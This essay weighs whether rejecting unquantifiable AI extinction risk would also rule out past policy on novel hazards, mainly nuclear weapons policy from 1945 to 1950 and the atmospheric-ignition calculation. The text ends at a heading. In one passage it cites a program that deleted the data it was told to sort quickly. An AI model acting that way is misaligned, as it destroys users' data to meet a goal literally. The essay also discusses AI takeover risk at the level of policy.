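# Whether rejecting unquantifiable AI risk would also rule out policy on other novel hazards

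## The argument against AI extinction probabilities and the charge that it proves too much

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, such as humanity losing control of its future. Nobody has observed such an event, so people who estimate its likelihood tend to offer a personal number, nicknamed P(doom). Researchers, company heads and policymakers now quote these numbers to one another, though there is no standard method for producing them. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, each number reflects the judgement of the person giving it about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to keep AI systems to their makers' intentions, and how well governments will cope.

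In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of the probability of AI extinction and should reject policies that restrict AI development. Critics answered that governments have often acted on dangers nobody could quantify, and that some of those decisions were right. If Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning would also have ruled out those decisions, then it "proves too much", which is philosophers' term for an argument that must be flawed because it leads to a clearly false conclusion. Whether the charge is correct depends on what officials knew about atomic weapons, recombinant DNA or aerosol sprays when they acted, and on whether they had any numbers to go on.

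### The case against the numbers

The argument starts from the political premise that a government acting on a forecast must explain it, because other people bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with a tipster quoting odds on a horse race, who owes nobody an explanation. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the strength of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open releases of AI models, which anyone may download and run. It would take something valuable from people and firms now to prevent a harm that many of them think will never come. The forecast behind it therefore needs a justification that a sceptic could accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor can think of only three kinds.

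An inductive estimate predicts an event from how often it occurred in a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. A car insurer might use all drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by age and type of car. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder in geopolitics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to "superforecasting", pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree and that no reference class is ever simply correct, but they think the problem is far worse for extinction by AI than for geopolitical events. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution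 and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and none of these classes bears on that.

Writers on the other side of the debate had already made much the same complaint. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a blog post attacking the idea that an uncertain danger is a small one, calls trading rival base rates back and forth "reference class tennis". Picking a base rate takes as much argument as picking a probability. The two sides therefore agree that induction fails here but disagree about what follows.

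A deductive estimate comes from an accepted model of how the system works. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as impact energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics then give the size at which an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain performs. That assumption is shaky, as are the assumptions about how much computation the brain performs, and the estimate still leaves out the question of control.

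That leaves the subjective probability, a number expressing a person's degree of belief, whatever its basis. Narayanan and Kapoor call these numbers guesses and point out that they vary widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. The written rationales contained casual speculation and hardly any quantitative modelling.

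Risk scientists are more accepting of subjective probability than Narayanan and Kapoor are. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends it where frequencies are unavailable, perhaps as a range instead of a single value, provided that assessors state what knowledge the probability rests on and how strong that knowledge is. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they also want forecasts to come with the evidence and method. They object to AI extinction probabilities because they consider the knowledge behind them very weak.

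A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still point to a track record, meaning past predictions checked against outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill does not carry over between unlike subjects, so someone who predicts elections well need not be believed about an alien landing. They add that exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a track record. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor of ε = 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, F's average advantage is of order ε². Individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1.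 Averaging over N questions reduces the noise to about √(0.1/N), so N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, before F reliably scores better. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, F's advantage is of order ε³, and N must be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The calculation is correct for its set-up, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding from it that nobody could detect such a bias empirically. F and G answer separate sets of questions, nearly all about ordinary events, and a test using only rare events would reveal much more. Suppose G says 1% on 300 unrelated questions and none of the events happens. If the true rate were 1%, that result would occur only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Enough resolved questions about rare events can therefore reveal a habit of exaggerating their probability. They would not give a reason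 to trust the same forecaster on extinction, and there the argument rests on the lack of a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule encourages higher forecasts too, since it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, so there is less reason to trust the average, though this doesn't show that the true risk is low.

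Whether officials believe the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.01% matters because cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability, so an outcome with value U and a 10% chance counts as 0.1 × U. For a harm that would kill eight billion people, a 1% chance comes to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. On the larger figure, even halting AI development could seem justified. A very large decision would therefore depend on which of the two probabilities officials chose, when nobody can show that one is more accurate than the other.

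This leaves an unquantified risk, meaning a possible harm for which no probability is both available and widely accepted as justified. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 described events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that the most advanced AI systems pose a worse problem, because analysts cannot even list the relevant events.

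### What the argument leaves alone

Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for government action. They exempt asteroid risk because there is a basis for estimating its probability. They also exempt robust policies, which they describe as helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and compatible with a range of estimates. Forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, may also inform policy where the stakes are lower, since forecasters can build up a track record on them. The law-review site Jotwell, discussing the pair's later work, reads them as opposing only AI safety laws they see as overly aggressive, and not laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

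Narayanan and Kapoor exempted research funding from their argument only in 2025. In their 2024 essay, they listed a vast increase in spending on extinction risk among the drastic conclusions that bad numbers might encourage. They added the exemption when they restated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. There they argue that requiring a licence to develop certain AI models limits freedom, while paying for defences against AI does not, and they call for more funding of research on risks.

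A robust policy can still be restrictive, though. The same paper recommends requiring developers of high-stakes AI systems to disclose information, which they might prefer not to do. Narayanan and Kapoor support this requirement because it helps under almost any view of the risk, so their position already allows some compulsion without a probability estimate.

### Tokson, Englander and Hickman

Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, stated the objection from history most fully in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He argued that the principle about beliefs reasonable people can reject would, if taken seriously, invalidate "a massive swath of current laws and regulations". He cited climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as fields in which policymakers have addressed risks they could only estimate or guess at. He concluded that uncertainty alone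 should not rule out regulation, and recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Tokson concedes that regulation might still be wrong if the uncertain benefits of AI outweigh its uncertain harms, and that AI is at present more uncertain than the three cases he compares it with. Carpenter and colleagues explain the second point. In drug safety, analysts already know what liver damage looks like and need only learn how often a given dose causes it. Climate scientists have defined quantities to measure and physical models to project them. But medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count drug harms. A field that can quantify its hazards today may have been unable to do so when governments first acted, so the comparison with AI has to use what was known then.

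Tokson's examples are thin because he names fields rather than specific decisions. "Addressed" could mean a ban, a treaty without binding targets, a vaccination campaign or a research grant, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to only some of these. Without a particular policy, a date and a record of what officials knew, the examples show only that governments act under uncertainty, which is not in dispute.

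Tokson also defends the estimates themselves. He divides extinction into three stages: someone builds an AI more capable than people, its makers fail to align it with human goals, and humanity dies out as other displaced species have. He finds a partial precedent for each, such as machines that already beat people at chess and Go, a program that deleted the data it was told to sort quickly, and the extinctions that humans and invasive animals have caused. He says that one then needs only to multiply the probabilities of the stages. This is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, but it also compounds disagreement. If reasonable people could put each stage anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product ranges from 0.1% to about 73%. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already considered animal extinctions and rejected them as a guide. Dividing the problem into stages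 makes it clearer where people disagree, but it does not produce a number that a sceptic must accept.

Tokson cites a survey as showing that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. But the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3%, so at least half of them were well below 10%. The samples and questions differed, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against relying on such estimates.

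Aryeh Englander made a shorter objection in a comment beneath the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Englander asked how anyone can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to help if the risk is high.

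Englander's point seems right but limited. The claim that a policy raises a probability is itself a claim about probabilities, and the essay leaves the support for it to later work. Narayanan and Kapoor move some way towards Englander's position in the 2025 paper. They say that the consequences of every option, including inaction, are uncertain in direction as well as size, and they define a robust policy as one that remains helpful, or at least not harmful, if its key assumptions turn out to be wrong. That definition applies to optimistic assumptions too. But Englander's point does not address the claim about who bears the burden of proof. Someone can be wholly unsure whether a ban helps and still hold that the people proposing it must make the case.

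Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of numerical probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone who discusses the future forecasts it, and that words do this badly because people read "very unlikely" in very different ways. Numbers, she argues, let two people see how far apart they are and what evidence would move each of them. Her example is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, Foreign Policy ran a piece saying Russia probably would not move on Ukraine, Al Jazeera ran one saying it would not invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman also cites James Acton, who compared forecasting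 nuclear use with forecasting a current US election from only the results before 1804, but still thought the attempt worthwhile.

The Ukraine case helps Hickman's argument less than it appears to, because it concerned a geopolitical event a few months off, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have shown skill at predicting those. Hickman is more persuasive when she asks Narayanan and Kapoor for numbers of their own. She asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, as they say restrictions would, and what range of estimates their favoured policies are meant to suit. Someone who declines to state a probability still has to weigh one danger against another, and an unstated estimate is harder to criticise than a stated one. Still, the fact that numbers help organise a discussion is far from enough to justify coercing people on the basis of them. Hickman leaves open what governments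 should do.

### The objection, premise by premise

The historical objection becomes easier to test once its steps are separate:

1. The rule: a government may not restrict people in order to prevent a harm unless it has a justified probability of that harm.
2. A government adopted policy X, which restricted people, with no such probability.
3. Policy X was justified.
4. So the rule is wrong.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the rule has to challenge the example, X. One way is to show that X had a grounded estimate. Officials may have had data on similar accidents, or a model good enough to calculate the harm, even if they never published a percentage. In that case premise 2 is false, and X doesn't show whether officials should act without a grounded estimate.

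A defender of the rule can also deny that X was justified, since governments have banned harmless things and spent heavily on dangers that never arrived. This reply is always available, but it becomes less plausible with each use. Calling one famous precaution a mistake is an unusual opinion, but a defender who has to say the same of all of them has conceded the critics' charge that the rule would exclude policy on other novel hazards.

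The remaining reply is that X was robust, meaning that its burdens were small enough, or its other benefits large enough, that it made sense even if the hazard was imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly allow such policies, so X would not break their rule. But if every restriction that turned out well is called "robust" in retrospect, the rule no longer forbids anything. Whether a policy was robust has to depend on its burdens and other benefits as people could have judged them at the time.

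It matters whether Narayanan and Kapoor hold a rule without exceptions or a presumption, such as the view that more restrictive policies need stronger evidence. A single clear counterexample would refute the rule but would weaken the presumption much less.

### Two claims that sound alike

Much of the dispute runs together two claims:

- **Claim A:** AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy.
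- **Claim B:** restrictive policy needs a justified probability.

Claim A is about a kind of evidence, and claim B is about what a government must have before it acts. Suppose a government bans a chemical because a laboratory has shown how it does damage, without anyone citing a probability. If the ban was right, and none of the three ways out applies, claim B is false. The example doesn't affect claim A, since a person can reject every P(doom) estimate and still support restrictions on AI for some other reason. To challenge claim A, a critic would need a case in which officials relied on ungrounded numbers and made a better decision because of them. Even that case would count only by analogy, because claim A is specifically about AI.

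Narayanan and Kapoor assert claim A in the title of their 2024 essay and call it their "central claim". They never state claim B explicitly. They come closest in the essay's conclusion, where they tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and in a footnote on the burden of evidence, where they say that people who call for freedom-restricting policies must justify their probability estimates. They place the burden on those people because they cite high estimates to defend the policies, so it does not apply to someone who argues for a restriction without citing an estimate.

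Yet the conclusion needs something like claim B. If P(doom) figures are worthless, it follows only that nobody should cite them. To reject restrictions on that basis, one must also assume that no other justification is available, or that none would be enough without a number. The liberal principle could supply that assumption, but it does not mention probability. It requires reasons that reasonable people cannot reject, and a well-understood mechanism might provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing suggests the weaker reading. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they accept that precaution can be warranted and say that it needs a stronger justification.

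Other sceptics come closer to claim B. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* asks whether governments should "halt progress or divert public energy" for risks that are impossible to quantify accurately, a question that applies to research budgets as well as bans. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) defends the opposite principle, that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before taking a risk seriously. Taking a risk seriously need not mean restricting anyone, so this principle does not contradict claim B outright. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 paper, argues against labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority, a disagreement about priorities as much as about proof.

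So if Tokson's history is accurate, it refutes claim B. His only answer to claim A is his defence of the estimates, which is the weaker half of his reply.

### Four questions for every case

Using a past policy against claim B, or defending claim B from it, means settling four things about that policy:

1. **What precedent existed?** A run of similar events would have supported an inductive estimate, whether or not anyone made one.
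2. **What estimates existed, and did the decision use them?** Officials sometimes had numbers and ignored them, and sometimes produced numbers after they had made up their minds.
3. **How well did people understand the mechanism?** The causal mechanism is the chain of steps by which a hazard would do its harm. Where scientists can examine each step separately, they may have good grounds for action without an overall probability.
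4. **What did the policy restrict, and was it justified on what people then knew?** A research grant does not test claim B at all. Nor does hindsight settle the matter, since a reasonable precaution can turn out to have been unnecessary and a reckless gamble can come off.

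## Nuclear weapons policy, 1945 to 1950

Between 1945 and 1950, American officials had to make policy on a weapon that threatened whole nations, with almost no precedent. The United States had used two atomic bombs against a country that had none, but there had never been a war in which both sides had them. Physicists could calculate what a bomb would do to a city, but they had no comparable way to calculate whether anyone would start a nuclear war or how soon another country would be able to.

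Most of the policies in these years concerned what the government would build or what it would offer other governments. Only the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed lasting legal limits on American citizens and firms, so it is the most direct test of claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability. The other decisions are better evidence of how officials reasoned without probabilities and how accurate their forecasts were.

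### The Franck Report

Five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago sent the War Department their views on how the bomb would affect world politics. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against using it on Japan without warning. The scientists preferred to demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on international control.

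The Franck Report argued for international control of nuclear weapons by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy would fail within a few years because British, French, German and Soviet physicists already knew the basic science. Buying up the world's uranium would also fail. The size of the Soviet Union's ore reserves was unknown, but the country covered a fifth of the earth's land, and the report judged the probability that it had no large reserves "too small to serve as a basis for security". A bigger stockpile would not protect American cities from a sudden attack, because an outnumbered enemy might be more tempted to strike first. The report concluded that an arms race was certain without international control, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

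The remark about uranium is the only explicit statement of probability in their argument about an arms race, and it has no number. They used it to argue that the country should not stake its safety on Soviet territory having little uranium without a good reason to believe that. Aryeh Englander similarly asked Narayanan and Kapoor why their preferred policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

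Franck and colleagues were much more exact about the weapon. They expected that within ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, working at 6% efficiency, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. The estimate was deductive. At that efficiency 1.2 kilograms would undergo fission, and splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as 17,000 or 18,000 tons of TNT. Eight weeks after their report, a bomb of roughly 15,000 tons destroyed more than four square miles of Hiroshima, which confirmed the scale of the estimate.

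Their most drastic proposal also depended on the political forecast. Without an international agreement, they thought the only effective protection was to disperse the country's major cities and essential industries until no 500 square miles held enough to be worth attacking. They admitted the "staggering difficulties" and asked only for experts to study the idea. Still, moving tens of millions of people because of an unquantified risk of war is the kind of policy that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, and few people now regret that the government didn't disperse the cities.

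Franck and colleagues were right about the arms race. They also thought it likely to lead to war. No nuclear war has followed in eight decades, but this is weaker evidence against them than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would still be about a 45% chance of eighty years without one (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). At 5% a year, that chance would be below 2%. Even in hindsight, the record is strong evidence against the highest estimates of annual risk but is consistent with a wide range of lower ones.

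Other project scientists claimed less authority on political questions. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, written five days after the Chicago document, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. In *General Summary* (1945), the closing chapter of the project's official public account, the physicist Henry Smyth also called the open questions political and social, and said that the public should debate them.

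### International control and the Atomic Energy Act

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, published the plan now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants, who included Oppenheimer, doubted that if countries ran their own uranium plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors could reliably detect a secret switch to making weapons. So they proposed that an international authority control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run every dangerous plant itself. Any nation caught mining its own uranium would then be in breach, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert the others well before it had a usable arsenal.

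The plan gave no probabilities for war or cheating. Its argument was based on how a bomb is made, which requires fissile material and therefore, at that time, ore and enormous factories. The need for uranium gave nuclear control a physical bottleneck, which some writers say AI lacks. The consultants could examine each step of production and ask whether anyone could carry it out undetected. They had no similar method for predicting whether the Soviet Union would agree.

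Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a warning that included no probability estimate. Days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing bombs before setting up controls. When the United Nations commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never carried out because it needed Soviet consent.

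By then Congress had already passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and, with narrow exceptions, the plants that made it. It barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons. It also created a class of secrets called "restricted data", broad enough to cover a physicist's own new ideas about weapons, and set a maximum penalty of death for passing them on with intent to injure the United States. The act shut out Britain, a partner in the wartime project, by blocking exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

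In the opening section of the Act, Congress called the bomb's military significance evident but said that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined". It still put the whole future industry under state ownership. Legislators had no estimate of how likely a private owner was to lose plutonium, sell it or build a bomb. The second premise of the historical objection, that the government acted without a justified probability, is therefore true here.

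State ownership of bomb material is easier to defend than the rest of the Act, because Hiroshima had shown what a few kilograms could do. The immediate burden was also small, since the government had built nearly all the plants and there was no private nuclear industry to expropriate. Someone who wants to keep claim B could call the policy robust on that ground, but this reply is not quite enough. If nobody would ever have misused the material, private firms would have lost years of work on reactors for nothing, and Congress did loosen the rules in 1954 so that companies could own reactors. People support the ban on private plutonium because they understand what plutonium can do, and they do not wait for an estimate of how many owners would misuse it. The ban is therefore a counterexample to a strict version of claim B. It does little to weaken the milder view that severe restrictions need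 strong evidence, because the evidence of harm was about as strong as it could be.

Secrecy is harder to defend. It heavily burdened scientists and allies, and its value depended on how long it would delay a Soviet bomb. Franck and colleagues in Chicago had warned that secrecy would gain no more than a few years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, before Congress began work on the Act. Congress did not know about Fuchs, so his spying does not show that its decision was unreasonable at the time. Franck's warning is more relevant, but several people in government disagreed with it.

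### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

Officials forecast when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. They soon learned who was right, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, heads of wartime research | September 1944 | A capable nation could reach the American position in three or four years | 1947 to 1948 |
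| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | Spring 1945 | About twenty years | About 1965 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start | 1948 to 1949 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |

Groves had better access to secret information than anyone else in 1945, yet his forecast of the first Soviet bomb was off by about sixteen years. He thought poorly of Soviet industry and believed the country lacked good uranium ore, while the United States and Britain were quietly buying up supplies elsewhere. After the war the Soviet Union mined uranium in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Franck and colleagues had named the Czechoslovak deposits as a weakness in any attempt to corner the market. Their forecast came closest to the true date, but partly for the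 wrong reasons, because they had assumed that Soviet scientists would retrace the American steps themselves, and espionage spared those scientists some of the work. That one success is weak evidence that such forecasts were reliable.

The CIA's error was odder because the agency made its forecast only eight weeks before the test. Its analysts had given a range, which seems cautious, but the test fell outside it. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, analysts still unaware of it issued another estimate with the same dates. None of the forecasts in the table included a percentage. Readers of "most probably mid-1953" had to guess whether the analysts thought a test in 1949 was nearly impossible or just unlikely. Molly Hickman complains about this vagueness in verbal forecasts.

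The mistake affected policy because it left officials shocked by an event that had been predicted. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test on 3 September, and Truman announced it to the public on the 23rd. He had been holding down the defence budget while military planners counted on several more years of monopoly. In October he approved a large expansion of fission bomb production. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged his colleagues to respond with the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a far more powerful weapon on which physicists had worked for seven years without practical result. Officials could have considered this response for four years if they had taken the Chicago forecast seriously. Instead, the government settled the question, one of the largest in its history, in about four months of highly secret argument.

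Narayanan and Kapoor worry mostly about forecasters who exaggerate danger. Groves and the CIA underestimated it by expecting the first Soviet bomb too late, and officials who trusted them were badly prepared. But even a correct date would not have determined which policy to adopt. Franck and colleagues expected a Soviet bomb by about 1949 and wanted international control, while someone else with the same forecast could have argued in 1945 for building hydrogen bombs.

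### The hydrogen bomb and NSC-68

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a thermonuclear weapon. On 30 October 1949 all eight members present advised against it. In their report, they put the chance that an imaginative and concerted effort would produce the weapon within five years at better than even. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device three years later, on 1 November 1952, after Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller had found a new way to build one. The committee therefore had a usable estimate on the technical question, and the result was consistent with it.

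They opposed the weapon for reasons other than that estimate. Six members argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its power might become an instrument of genocide, and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. They thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built one anyway, and they hoped American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further, calling the weapon evil in itself, and suggested inviting other nations to pledge not to develop it. Nobody said how likely the Soviet government was to follow the example or keep the pledge.

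On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, citing his responsibility to ensure that the country could defend itself against "any possible aggressor". According to officials who were present, his final meeting on the subject lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

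Both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate reasoned about the worst case, as Tokson's maximin rule recommends, and their disagreement shows how little help that rule may be. At worst, building the bomb would lead to a war fought with weapons of unlimited size, and refusing would leave the Soviet government as the only one that had them. Oppenheimer's committee thought the war was the worse prospect, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff found a Soviet monopoly intolerable. Maximin could not settle which was worse, and it gave no weight to opinions about how the Soviet Union would respond, which were the one thing that might have helped.

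Truman had also ordered a general review of strategy. A group under Paul Nitze at the State Department finished it in April 1950. The resulting paper, NSC-68, described a Soviet leadership bent on dominating the world and recommended rapid rearmament. It used CIA estimates of Soviet capability, which were 10 to 20 atomic bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954. Nitze's group reasoned that delivering 100 of them would seriously damage the United States, so it treated 1954 as a critical date. NSC-68 gave no probability that Soviet leaders would order such an attack.

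The stockpile forecast was fairly good. Decades later, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated that the Soviet Union had about 150 weapons in 1954. But the attack never came. A capability estimate can therefore be nearly right while the policy depends on an untested judgement about intentions. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after which American defence spending more than tripled within three years.

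### The case that these policies were mistaken

The historical objection works only if these policies were right, and informed people have argued that most of them were wrong. Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, which gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse his plan. Secrecy damaged relations with Britain, which built its own bomb, and did not prevent a Soviet one. George Kennan, the diplomat best known for the policy of containing Soviet power, thought that NSC-68 misread Soviet intentions and relied too much on arms.

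The hydrogen bomb decision has received the most careful criticism. In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined the alternatives and concluded that the United States could have followed the committee's advice at little risk. He argued that even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, the United States could have caught up quickly and had a large lead in fission bombs, one of which yielded the equivalent of 500,000 tons of TNT in a 1952 test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or as foolishness. His account weakens the committee's hope of setting an example, but not York's argument, which did not depend on Soviet goodwill.

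None of these verdicts is certain, but a defender of claim B does not need certainty. Rejecting the crash programme or the secrecy rules is a respectable position among people who know the history, so the defender can easily deny that those policies were justified. But if keeping the rule also meant calling state control of plutonium a mistake, that would be a serious objection to the rule.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

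The physicists faced one question about the end of the world that physics could answer, which was whether the heat of an atomic bomb might set off nuclear reactions in the air. Teller raised it with a small group at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, and that he himself worked on the problem and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely".

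Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest version of the calculation in August 1946, in the Los Alamos report LA-602. Fusion heats the air, but hot electrons radiate energy, and most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy at least as fast as radiation removes it. The safety factor is the ratio of the rate of energy loss to the rate of energy gain, so the reaction dies out if the factor is above 1 at every temperature.

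Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, which gave each a target area of two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In earlier experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the peak values were only about an eighth of a barn. The three also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts and that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

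Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, about 1.6, at slightly above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb. Reaching that temperature would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than anything then planned. In a fireball that large, Compton scattering, named after Arthur Compton, would also help to stop the burning, because light would pick up energy from the hot electrons on its way out and carry away more heat.

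The factor of 1.6 is low partly because it already includes assumptions that exaggerate the danger. If nitrogen nuclei had reacted with each other only as readily as nitrogen reacts with neutrons, the rate of heating would have been sixteen times lower and the factor about 26. The factor also means that, on LA-602's assumptions, the reaction never spreads, so the report gives no probability of ignition. The remaining risk was that the assumptions or the reasoning were wrong, which the calculation could not measure. LA-602 acknowledges this at the end, where it mentions the distant possibility of some less simple kind of burning and calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

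Later work resolved most of the remaining uncertainty. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains. But predictions based on bomb physics could still be wrong. In 1954 the Bravo device exploded with about two and a half times its predicted force because its designers, who understood the main mechanism, had wrongly treated one form of lithium as nearly inert.

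*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes LA-602 as an inconclusive study that preceded Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. LA-602 was in fact completed thirteen months after Trinity, so its closing doubts cannot show what people knew on the day. Konopinski and Teller had written an earlier report in 1943, and Bethe insisted that the matter was settled before the test. Teller was less definite, telling Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Häggström is therefore probably right that some uncertainty remained, but he cites the wrong document as evidence.

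Bethe sounded more certain as the years passed. After the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", Time reported. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken" and said that it needed detailed examination. In 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". Narayanan and Kapoor's principle calls for a justification that sceptics can assess. A sound justification existed, but the government kept LA-602 classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, so sceptics outside the project could not inspect it. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, complained in March 1946 that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

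### "Three in a million" and the Compton constant

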